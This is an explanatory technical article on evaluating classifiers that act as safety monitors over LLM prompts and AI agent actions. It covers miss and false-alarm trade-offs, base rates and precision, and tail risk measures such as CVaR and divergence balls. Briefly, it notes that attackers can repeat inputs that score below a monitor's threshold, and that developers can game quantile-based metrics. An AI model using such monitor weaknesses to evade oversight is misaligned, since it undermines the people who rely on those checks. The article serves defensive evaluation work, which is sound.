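# Tail-sensitive evaluation metrics for classifiers used as safety monitors

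## Safety monitors, their two kinds of error, and why averages mislead

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores the items another system receives or produces, such as prompts, responses, whole conversations or images, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) run monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon. They also run them on AI agents, language models that act through software tools, to stop an agent before it deletes or leaks something. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named monitoring as one of four open problems and called for detectors that combine high recall with a low false alarm rate, because too many false alarms lead to "alarm fatigue" among operators.

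Most monitors in 2026 take one of three forms. Text classifiers such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard are language models trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller model that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing a text. The monitored model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. A judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions on what to flag. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared text monitors and probes on the same responses and found that text monitors were more accurate overall, while probes needed far less compute. Developers also combine the forms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a probe for the clear cases and passed about 8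 percent of items to a judge. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Write s for the score and τ for the threshold: the monitor raises an alarm when s > τ. It can then go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful item that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is a harmless item that raises one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, give the usual definitions:

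- miss rate = missed harmful items ÷ all harmful items
- false alarm rate = harmless items that raise an alarm ÷ all harmless items

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is one minus the miss rate.

Lowering the threshold τ reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A similar trade-off appears across different monitors. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 items, half of them misbehaviour, and most of the models had a low rate of one error and a high rate of the other.

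Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed judge that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. A fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real dangerous actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flags. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4 percent and the miss rate rose to 17 percent. The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52. This imbalance is typical because real harmful examples are scarce.

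To see every available trade at once, an evaluator can slide τ from the highest score to the lowest and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, compresses the curve into one number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is what random scores would get. It also has a direct reading as a probability. Draw one harmful and one harmless item at random, with scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

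AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a threshold, so it is a poor guide to how a monitor performs at the threshold it has to use. Suppose 2 percent of harmless items score above every harmful item and the other 98 percent score below every harmful item. The AUROC is high, at 0.98. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless items, the threshold has to fall within the scores of that top 2 percent, and the monitor detects no harmful items.

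In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out instructions an attacker has planted in its data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it detected none of 38 unsafe cases. That sample is small, and below the minimum of 40 that Gao had fixed in advance. The two figures also use different units, and a false alarm rate means little without its unit. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts by the agent, while the 5 percent limit applies to a case made up of ten attempts. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the case has a 40 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so holding the whole case to 5 percent takes a much higher threshold.

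### The base rate and precision

Each error rate looks at harmful items alone or at harmless items alone, so neither depends on how common harm is. What a human reviewer finds in the queue of alarms depends on it heavily. The base rate b is the share of all items that are harmful, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. With detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

precision = d·b ÷ (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

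Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 items a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful items and raises about 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, so precision is about 0.9 percent and a reviewer works through about 112 alarms for each correct one.

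A better detection rate would hardly help here, since even a rate of 100 percent gives a precision of only about 1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent raises precision to about 8 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate has to fall to roughly 0.009 percent, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless items.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) makes the same calculation for monitors that watch coding agents, at a base rate of 8.1 percent. Its language model judge detects 95.4 percent of the harmful runs and raises an alarm on 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.60. A monitor built from 847 text-matching rules detects 86.1 percent of the harmful runs but raises an alarm on 77.8 percent of the harmless ones, for a precision of 0.089. The middle row of the table shows these figures. The other two rows apply the same error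 rates at an even split of harmful and harmless runs and at the base rate of the example above.

| Base rate | Precision, language model judge | Precision, rule-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 53% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.01% |

As Felicia and colleagues point out, test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items make monitors that raise many false alarms look better than they are. Their own 8.1 percent is still about 800 times the base rate in the example, and it may be too high for a monitor on ordinary consumer traffic. The 5.6 percent is also a rough figure, since it comes from six false alarms in 108 harmless runs. Each of those runs shared its task with a harmful run, so they could well be harder to recognize as harmless than everyday work. If so, the real precision would be better than the figure in the table.

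Accuracy, the share of all items that the monitor classifies correctly, hides this problem and can also favor a monitor that does nothing. In the example, the monitor makes 10 misses and 9,999 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.0 percent. A monitor that never raises an alarm would make only 100 errors, all of them misses, and its accuracy would be higher, at 99.99 percent.

A balanced test set prevents a monitor from scoring well by never raising an alarm, but it can let one score well by always raising an alarm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) measures whether monitors can predict an unethical action from the innocent-looking steps before it, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in each of five domains, higher than all three dedicated safety classifiers in the comparison and a larger model from its own family. When half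 the test set is harmful, a monitor that raises an alarm on everything also has an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, detection rate 1), and this is very probably what Qwen3-0.6B was doing.

### Two tails

In discussions of monitors, the word "tail" refers to two different groups of items. One group consists of the rare missed harmful items that do the most damage. Two monitors can have the same miss rate because each misses ten of 100 harmful items. But if the first misses ten requests for insults, and the second misses nine of the same requests and one working plan for an attack on a hospital network, the second monitor is worse.

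A low average error can hide a high miss rate on one kind of attack. Kramár and colleagues score each monitor by a weighted average of its error rates over nine test sets. A simple linear probe had an average error of 6.2 percent but missed 99.1 percent of the attacks in very long prompts. The probe they selected for further work did much better on long prompts and had an average error of 2.6 percent, but it still missed 42.5 percent of the attacks that another language model had rewritten as part of a story.

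The other tail consists of the highest-scoring harmless items, which determine the threshold. If the operator of the million-item service allows false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless items, τ must be the score that about 1,000 of them exceed. Lowering the scores of the remaining 998,900 would not change τ. Detection then depends on how many harmful items score above τ.

Which harmless items score high enough to cause false alarms depends on the traffic. In cybersecurity, many of them are honest questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach worked. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent on ordinary short prompts, 6.7 percent on harmless look-alikes, and 11.5 percent on longer look-alike conversations. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, were 0.3, 14.1 and 19.7 percent. A threshold chosen on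 a test set without look-alikes would therefore be too low for a service that security professionals use heavily.

Kramár and colleagues deal with this by stating openly how much each kind of error counts. When they choose a threshold, they weight the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic by 50, the miss rate by 5, and the false alarm rate on look-alikes by 2. They reason that real attacks are very rare in the traffic, so even a small false alarm rate on everyday prompts would affect many people. That seems reasonable for a consumer product, but the weights depend on a judgement about how bad each error is, and another operator could defend quite different ones.

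### When an average is enough

A proof that a system behaves well in a 1 − ε fraction of cases does not establish how it behaves in the remaining ε. According to *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), safety arguments based on "average-case" behaviour do not give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. Even without an attacker, according to the agenda, a single error could do substantial harm in areas such as medicine or automated AI research.

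UK AISI's agenda covers AI systems in general and describes the problem without measuring it. The argument also applies to monitors, perhaps more readily than to the systems they watch. An average miss rate describes harmful items drawn at random from a test set, but attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Someone who finds a wording that scores below the threshold can send it a thousand times, and the miss rate on those items will be close to 100 percent regardless of the average.

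A reasonable argument for averages is that a well-estimated average may be more useful than a tail figure that is mostly noise. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that, for a fixed relative precision, the number of labelled runs an evaluator needs grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Estimating an error rate with a standard error of about a tenth of its value takes roughly 100 observed errors, which means about 1,000 items if the rate is 10 percent and about 100,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

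The reply is also strong when errors are independent and each does little harm. The 9,999 false alarms in the example would then vary by only about 100 from day to day (one standard deviation), so the operator could predict nearly all of the workload from the average. Anthropic designed its system so that each false alarm does little harm. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, the agent usually finds another way, and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The false alarms are less likely to be independent, since an agent that needs the same harmless command twice will probably trigger the same false alarm twice. The limit on repeated blocks prevents most of the resulting harm.

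This reasoning does not extend to misses, which can do far more harm than a retry, such as deleting a production database. Anthropic warns against using the judge in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. So averages look adequate for false alarms on ordinary traffic, at least while the false alarm rate is low enough for reviewers to keep up. For misses, they are adequate only where each miss does little harm and nobody is deliberately looking for inputs that the monitor misses.

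An evaluator who wants something better than an average has several decisions to make, and it helps to make them in order. The first is whether to report the mean loss, a quantile, or the average over the worst few percent of cases. All three require a loss, a number for how badly the monitor handled each item, and the choice of loss determines whether the hospital attack counts for more than the insult. The second is the operating point, usually the highest false alarm rate the operator can accept. The evaluator then has to decide which groups of items, such as types of harm or languages, need separate figures, and check whether the test set contains enough harmful items to support them. It makes sense to fix the threshold and ask what guarantee comes with it only after these steps. The last decision is how far to rely on that guarantee once the monitor receives inputs unlike those in the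 test set.

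## Summarising the worst losses: risk measures and uncertainty sets

A risk measure turns a whole list of losses, one for each item, into a single figure. Most of the theory comes from finance, where banks have to decide how much capital to hold against rare but large losses. The names come from there too, but nothing in the mathematics depends on money. Ten losses, in increasing order, are enough to show how the measures differ:

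0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10

They could belong to ten harmful items, six of which the monitor caught. The other four are misses of growing severity.

### Mean, maximum, quantile, CVaR and spectral measures

The mean is 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 and the maximum is 10. The p-quantile, q_p, is the smallest number t such that at least a share p of the losses are no larger than t. Eight of the ten losses are at most 2 and only seven are at most 1, so the 80 percent quantile is 2. In finance, the quantile q_{1−α} is called the value at risk (VaR) for a tail fraction α. It is the point where the worst α of the cases begins.

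Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that worst fraction. At α = 0.2 it covers the two largest of the ten losses, so it equals (5 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7.5. CVaR is also called mean excess loss, mean shortfall or tail VaR (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999, *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*), and many other authors call it expected shortfall.

If the largest loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 100.8 and CVaR to 502.5. The 80 percent quantile would still be 2.

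All of these measures are weighted averages of quantiles. For a weight function φ that is never negative and integrates to 1, the general form is

M_φ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) q_p(L) dp.

If φ also never decreases, so that a worse loss never gets less weight than a milder one, M_φ is a spectral measure. *Spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi, 2002) introduced this class to turn an investor's aversion to risk into a measure. For example, φ(p) = 2p gives the expected loss of the worse of two items drawn at random with replacement, which is 3.18 for the ten losses.

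| Measure | Weights on the ten losses, smallest first | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 on each | 1.8 |
| 80 percent quantile | 1 on the eighth | 2 |
| Spectral measure with φ(p) = 2p | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, …, 0.19 | 3.18 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 0.5 on each of the last two | 7.5 |
| Maximum | 1 on the last | 10 |

The quantile differs from the other measures because its weight drops back to zero for the two worst losses. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) allow such weightings when measuring the losses of machine learning models. One of their measures averages the quantiles over a range, for use when it is unclear where the outliers begin. Between the 60th and 90th percentiles of the ten losses, that average is (1 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7. It suits an evaluator who suspects that the most extreme losses are labelling errors, but those losses may be the most important ones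 for a safety monitor.

### When the tail fraction cuts through an item

At α = 0.25, the tail of the ten losses contains two and a half items, so the third-worst loss gets half weight and CVaR is (10 + 5 + ½ × 2) ÷ 2.5 = 6.4. The general formula is CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q_p dp, where q_p is the p-quantile of the losses and p runs from 1 − α to 1.

A common shortcut is to average every loss at or above the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev define CVaR this way in their 1999 paper, which is correct for the continuous loss distributions they assume. On a finite test set, the shortcut can give the wrong value. The 80 percent quantile of the ten losses is 2, and the losses at or above 2 average 17 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.7, while the CVaR is 7.5. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, clarified the competing definitions and showed that the version with partial weights keeps its good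 properties for every distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory of CVaR to losses that take discrete values, as in any finite sample. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the partial weight as "splitting the atom" of probability at the quantile.

Partial weights also make CVaR continuous in α, as Acerbi and Tasche prove. When α falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the quantile of the ten losses jumps from 2 to 5, while CVaR moves only from 7.5 to about 7.6. The quantile can also be unstable under sampling. In a random sample from a large population where the ten losses are equally common, the 80 percent quantile is 2 if at least 80 percent of the sampled losses are 2 or less, and 5 otherwise. Acerbi and Tasche cite a result showing that the sample quantile in such a case does not converge as the sample grows. The average over the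 worst fifth of the sample does converge, to 7.5.

Papers differ in what α stands for. Acerbi and Tasche use it for the tail fraction, as does the definition above. *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) uses it for the confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction. Snell and colleagues write β for the confidence level, and so do Rockafellar and Uryasev, who use α for a level of loss. On the ten losses, "CVaR at 0.2" is 7.5 if 0.2 is the tail fraction but 2.25 if it is the confidence level, because the average then covers the worst 80 percent. The factor in the formula usually shows which is meant, since it is 1/α when α is the tail fraction and 1/(1 − α) when α is the confidence level.

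### CVaR as a minimum

The main result of Rockafellar and Uryasev's paper is a formula for CVaR that needs neither sorting nor a quantile. In terms of the tail fraction,

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α },

where (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. In words: pick any level t, average the excess over t across all items, divide by α, and add t. The result is never below CVaR, and the best choice of t makes it equal to CVaR.

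For the ten losses at α = 0.2, the expression in braces is t plus half the total excess over t:

| t | Total excess over t | t + ½ × total excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minimum is 7.5, and every t from 2 to 5 attains it. The left end of that interval, t = 2, is the 80 percent quantile, so the calculation also gives the value at risk.

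The formula works because its total is smallest when t is the loss at which the worst α of the cases begins. Raising t by a small amount ε adds ε to the first term and subtracts ε × Pr(L > t) ÷ α from the second, so the total falls if more than a share α of the losses lie above t and rises if fewer do. At the minimum, the average excess over t across all cases, divided by α, is the average excess within the tail, and adding t gives the average loss there.

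The formula is most useful for optimization. The expression is convex in t, so it has no false minima, and each item contributes to it separately. A developer can therefore adjust t and a model's parameters at the same time, and for investment portfolios the problem reduces to linear programming. The same approach could train a monitor to keep its worst losses low.

Verma and colleagues argue that training a model to minimize CVaR improves calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and the frequencies that occur, on high-loss items but worsens it on the rest. In their simulation of a rare disease, training for CVaR cut the calibration error among patients with the disease from 21.1 to 7.5 percent, but the overall error also fell, from 6.4 to 3.7 percent. The simulation therefore supports the predicted improvement on high-loss items but gives little evidence of worse calibration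 elsewhere. The trade-off concerns training, so measuring CVaR on a finished monitor does not cause it.

### Coherence

What should a risk measure satisfy before anyone relies on it? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure with all of them coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that paper with starting the axiomatic theory. For a risk measure ρ applied to losses, the properties are:

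- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- Translation: adding a constant c to every loss adds c to the risk, so ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c.
- Positive scaling: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for every h > 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

The mean, the maximum, CVaR and every spectral measure have all four. The quantile satisfies everything except subadditivity.

Suppose an evaluator records two losses for each of ten conversations, one for help with cyberattacks and one for help with fraud. The monitor misses a serious cyberattack request in the first conversation and a serious fraud request in the second. Each miss has a loss of 10, and all other losses are zero. In each category 90 percent of the losses are zero, so at α = 0.15 the 85 percent quantile is zero. But when the evaluator adds the two losses within each conversation, only 80 percent of the totals are zero, and the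 85 percent quantile is 10. If two teams each used this quantile to measure tail risk in one category, both would report zero, although the combined tail risk is 10. CVaR at the same α is about 6.7 for each category and 10 for the total, which is below the sum of 13.3.

Subadditivity is useful to an operator who gets a separate figure for each type of harm, because the sum of those figures is an upper bound on the figure for all harms combined. It matters less to someone comparing two monitors on a single loss, because they have no figures to add. For them, the better objection to the quantile is that it does not reflect how bad the worst losses are.

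The failure also depends on the shape of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that value at risk is coherent for normally distributed losses, where the 95 percent quantile is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations and CVaR at α = 0.05 is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. They prove that, for such losses, the portfolio with the lowest variance among those with the same expected return also has the lowest value at risk and the lowest CVaR, so the choice of measure hardly matters. A monitor's losses are far from normally distributed, since most are zero and a few are large.

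Tasche (2002), in *Expected shortfall and beyond*, describes CVaR as the smallest coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below value at risk. In this sense, CVaR is the smallest correction to the quantile that makes it coherent.

### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

CVaR_α is the highest average loss that can be reached by reweighting the items, provided the weights still sum to one and no item gets more than 1/α times its original weight. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR this way for a finite data set of n items with equal original weights, so each item's new weight can be at most 1/(αn).

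Each of the ten losses starts with weight 0.1, and at α = 0.2 its weight can rise to at most 0.5. The weighting that gives the highest average loss puts 0.5 on each of the two worst losses, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. At α = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, so the two worst losses take 0.8 of the weight and the third worst takes the remaining 0.2. This gives 4 + 2 + 0.4 = 6.4, which matches the earlier calculation.

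The proof is short. Let r be the factor by which the reweighting multiplies each item's weight, so that 0 ≤ r ≤ 1/α and E[r] = 1. Then for any level t,

E[rL] = t + E[r(L − t)] ≤ t + E[r(L − t)₊] ≤ t + E[(L − t)₊] / α.

The equality holds because E[r] = 1. The first inequality replaces negative excesses with zero, and the second replaces r with its cap. So the expected loss under any permitted reweighting is at most the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for every t, and therefore at most its minimum. A reweighting reaches this minimum when t is the (1 − α)-quantile, r is 1/α for losses above t and 0 for losses below it, and the remaining weight goes to losses equal to t. Both inequalities then become equalities.

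This second description is the dual form of CVaR. The density ratio r is how many times more likely an item is under the new weights than under the old. The permitted reweightings form an uncertainty set, which is a set of distributions the monitor might face, so one can read CVaR as protection against a change in the mix of inputs.

Every coherent measure has a dual form. On a finite set of items, a risk measure ρ is coherent if and only if there is a set 𝒬 of probability distributions with

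ρ(L) = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L].

One direction is easy to verify, because the expectation under any single Q has all four properties and taking the worst case over Q preserves them. Subadditivity holds because the worst case of L₁ + L₂ must use the same Q for both losses, while the separate worst cases can each use a different Q, so their sum is at least as large.

For the converse, let 𝒬 contain every distribution Q such that E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X) for all losses X. Because ρ satisfies scaling and subadditivity, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives, for each loss L, a linear function that equals ρ at L and never exceeds it elsewhere. Monotonicity makes the function's weights non-negative and translation makes them sum to one, so the function is the expectation under some Q in 𝒬.

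*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extended the theory to infinite sets, where the representation theorem needs a continuity condition. The condition is that if losses L₁, L₂, … share a common bound, converge in probability to L, and each have risk at most c, then L also has risk at most c. Without it, the representation may need "distributions" that add up correctly over finitely many events but not over infinitely many. A test set is finite, so an evaluator can ignore the condition.

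The theorem also allows an evaluator to choose a measure by specifying the set of distributions the monitor might plausibly face. A set containing only the test distribution gives the mean, and a set containing every distribution over the test items gives the maximum. No set gives the quantile, because the quantile is not coherent.

### Divergence balls

Besides capping the density ratio, we can limit how far a distribution may move by limiting the total amount of change. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe divergence balls around the test distribution P. Each ball is the set of all distributions Q for which D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)] is at most some radius δ, where r is the density ratio of Q to P and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

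With f(r) = r log r, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the worst expected loss over the ball has a closed form up to one minimization:

sup of E_Q[L] over KL(Q‖P) ≤ δ = inf over λ > 0 of { λδ + λ log E_P[e^{L/λ}] }.

To derive it, fix λ and let Q_λ be the distribution that multiplies each item's weight by e^{L/λ} and then rescales the weights to sum to one. KL divergence is never negative, and writing out KL(Q‖Q_λ) ≥ 0 gives

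E_Q[L] ≤ λ KL(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[e^{L/λ}],

with equality when Q = Q_λ. Inside the ball KL(Q‖P) is at most δ, which gives the upper bound. Choosing λ so that Q_λ lies on the edge of the ball attains it. If the radius is too large for that, the weight moves entirely onto the largest losses and the result is the maximum.

When δ = log(1/α), this measure is known as the entropic value at risk. It is never below CVaR_α, because every reweighting that CVaR_α allows has a ratio of at most 1/α, hence a KL divergence of at most log(1/α), and so lies within the ball. On the ten losses with δ = log 5 ≈ 1.61, the measure equals about 8.9. The worst distribution puts 84 percent of the weight on the largest loss, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 allows at most 50 percent.

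The exponential makes the KL measure very sensitive to extreme losses. If losses are unbounded and their tail decays more slowly than any exponential, the measure is infinite at every positive radius, even when CVaR is finite. Scoring severity on a scale with a fixed maximum keeps the measure finite, but the top of the scale still dominates the result.

For the chi-square divergence, f(r) = (r − 1)², and the ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the losses. Since E[r] = 1,

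E_Q[L] = μ + E_P[(r − 1)(L − μ)] ≤ μ + √δ · σ

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Equality requires r = 1 + √δ (L − μ)/σ, which is a valid density ratio as long as it is nowhere negative. The ten losses have σ ≈ 3.12, so a ball of radius δ = 1 yields 1.8 + 3.12 ≈ 4.9.

At δ = 4 the formula would assign negative weights to the zero losses, so μ + 2σ ≈ 8.05 is only an upper bound. The true worst case is 8.0, with weights of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 on the losses 2, 5 and 10. The worst case over the ball is coherent at any radius, but mean plus two standard deviations is not. Raising one of the six zero losses to 0.1 makes the monitor slightly worse, yet lowers μ + 2σ from 8.048 to 8.047.

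CVaR, the KL measure and the chi-square measure belong to one family. Zhai and colleagues point out that CVaR is the limit of worst cases over balls in the Rényi divergence, whose order β controls how heavily it penalizes large density ratios. With the radius fixed at log(1/α), order 1 gives the KL ball, order 2 gives a chi-square ball of radius 1/α − 1, and the limit of infinite order caps the density ratio at 1/α, which gives CVaR.

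| Uncertainty set around the ten losses | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| The test distribution alone | 1.8 |
| Chi-square divergence at most 1 | 4.9 |
| Density ratio at most 5 (CVaR at α = 0.2) | 7.5 |
| Chi-square divergence at most 4 | 8.0 |
| KL divergence at most log 5 | 8.9 |
| Every distribution over the ten items | 10 |

The cap seems preferable for reporting. An operator can compare "no item becomes more than five times as common" with experience, but few people have any sense of what a KL divergence of 1.61 would mean for next month's traffic. The chi-square ball has a practical advantage when its radius is small, because an evaluator can then calculate the worst-case expected loss from just the mean and standard deviation of the losses.

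### Choosing a measure and a tail fraction

In the earlier example, two monitors each miss ten of 100 harmful items, but only the second misses the hospital attack. Suppose a missed insult has a loss of 1 and the missed attack has a loss of 100. The 95 percent quantile is then 1 for both monitors, but CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1 for the first and (100 + 4) ÷ 5 = 20.8 for the second.

The mean also separates these two monitors, at 0.10 and 1.09, so severity alone is not a reason to prefer CVaR. The two measures can rank monitors differently when one monitor has many mild losses and the other has a few grave ones. Over 100 harmful items, a monitor with 50 misses of loss 1 has a mean loss of 0.5, and one with a single miss of loss 40 has a mean loss of 0.4. The second monitor is better by the mean, but the first is better by CVaR at α = 0.05, with a value of 1 against 8. Which ranking is right depends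 on whether a grave miss is worse than its contribution to the total loss suggests, for instance because it can't be undone. If the losses already reflect everything that makes a miss bad, there is a fair case for the mean.

CVaR also adds nothing to the mean if α is too large. Once α is at least the share of items with a positive loss, the tail contains every error, and CVaR is simply the mean divided by α. Four of the ten losses are positive, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1.8 ÷ 0.5 = 3.6, and any two monitors with errors on no more than half of their items would rank the same way by CVaR as by the mean. This is easy to overlook when harm is rare. In the million-item service, the 10 misses and 9,999 false alarms together make up only about 1 percent of items. CVaR over all items at α = 0.05 would just be 20 times the mean. Calculated over the 100 harmful items alone, the same α picks out the worst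 five of the ten misses. An evaluator interested in misses should therefore take the tail over harmful items only, with α below the miss rate. (For losses that are only ever 0 or 1 even that does not help, which is a reason to grade the losses.)

A small α makes the estimate less precise, however, because it averages fewer items. Rockafellar and Uryasev name 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 as the usual tail fractions in finance (as confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99). With 500 harmful test items, α = 0.01 leaves five items to average. In the hospital example, relabelling one item would change CVaR from 20.8 to 1. The maximum is even more fragile because it depends on a single item. It can also only stay the same or rise as the test set grows, so maxima from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. The quantile is the least sensitive to one wrong label, for the same reason that it is insensitive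 to severity.

According to *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (2014), anyone who understands a quantile can also understand the average beyond it. That seems right, so an operator who can explain a quantile should also be able to explain CVaR. The paper also describes CVaR as harder to manipulate. A developer who knows that a regulator will look at the 95 percent quantile over harmful items can make it zero by keeping the miss rate at or below 5 percent, however dangerous the remaining misses are.

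The quantile is easier to check afterwards. If a bank states a 95 percent value at risk, an auditor can check whether losses exceeded it on about 5 percent of days. *Cutting edge*, an introduction in the trade magazine Risk, reports the criticism that expected shortfall (CVaR) allows no such test. Regulators had proposed to set capital by expected shortfall but test the banks' models by value at risk, which left the size of the losses beyond the quantile untested. The same article introduces a new test by Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely, so the criticism was already in dispute. For a monitor, the obstacle is mostly a lack of data, because checking CVaR requires a severity for each of the worst misses in actual use, and operators discover few of those.

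When misses vary in severity, CVaR over the harmful items looks like the best default, with α as small as the number of test items allows. The quantile at the same α is worth reporting too, because it marks where the tail begins and an operator can check it by counting. If only a few items fall in the tail, listing them individually is more informative than any average.

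## Choosing what to count as a loss

Most test sets for monitors record only whether the monitor handled each item correctly, so every loss is 0 or 1. On such losses, CVaR contains no more information than the ordinary error rate e:

CVaR_α = min{1, e/α}.

The proof uses the dual form of CVaR, which is the highest weighted average loss when the weights sum to 1 and no item in a test set of n gets a weight above 1/(αn). When losses are 0 or 1, the weighted average is the total weight on the errors. An error rate of e gives en errors, so this total is at most en ÷ (αn) = e/α. It also cannot exceed 1, and some choice of weights always reaches the smaller of the two limits.

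Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 1,000 harmful items, a miss rate of 2 percent. At α = 0.05 each item's weight can be at most 1/50, so the 20 misses get 0.4 of the weight and CVaR is 0.4. A monitor with a miss rate of 3 percent has a CVaR of 0.6. CVaR reaches 1 at a miss rate of 5 percent and stays at 1 for all higher rates, so it is the same for a monitor that misses 6 percent of harmful items and one that misses 60 percent.

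Real monitors often exceed that limit. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. At α = 0.05, CVaR over the harmful items is 1 for both models.

### How far the collapse extends

Zhai and colleagues consider the choice between deterministic classifiers, which always give the same verdict on the same item. Their Proposition 1 states that, within any family of these, a classifier with the lowest error rate on a data set also has the lowest CVaR. If the lowest error rate is below α, a classifier with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest error rate. Otherwise every classifier in the family has a CVaR of 1.

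Hu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for divergence balls. Their Theorem 1 covers 0/1 losses and a ball of fixed radius. It shows that the classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case error, as long as that worst-case error is below 1. If a classifier's worst-case error is 1, every classifier with the same or a higher error rate also has a worst-case error of 1. The theorem holds for any type of classifier, provided the function f that defines the divergence is convex with f(1) = 0.

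The proof starts from any permitted reweighting and averages the density ratio over all the errors, then separately over all the correct items. This leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. So there is always a worst case with only two ratios, r₁ for errors and r₀ for correct items, and the worst-case error is e·r₁. For a given ball, r₁ depends only on e. The rest of the proof shows that e·r₁ rises with e until it reaches 1.

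The problem is general because the share of 1s, which is the error rate, completely describes a distribution of 0/1 losses. Any measure that depends only on the distribution must therefore be a function of the error rate. The table compares two monitors on the measures from the previous section.

| Measure | Miss rate 2% | Miss rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent quantile | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral measure with φ(p) = 2p | 0.040 | 0.059 |
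| Chi-square divergence at most 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence at most log 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

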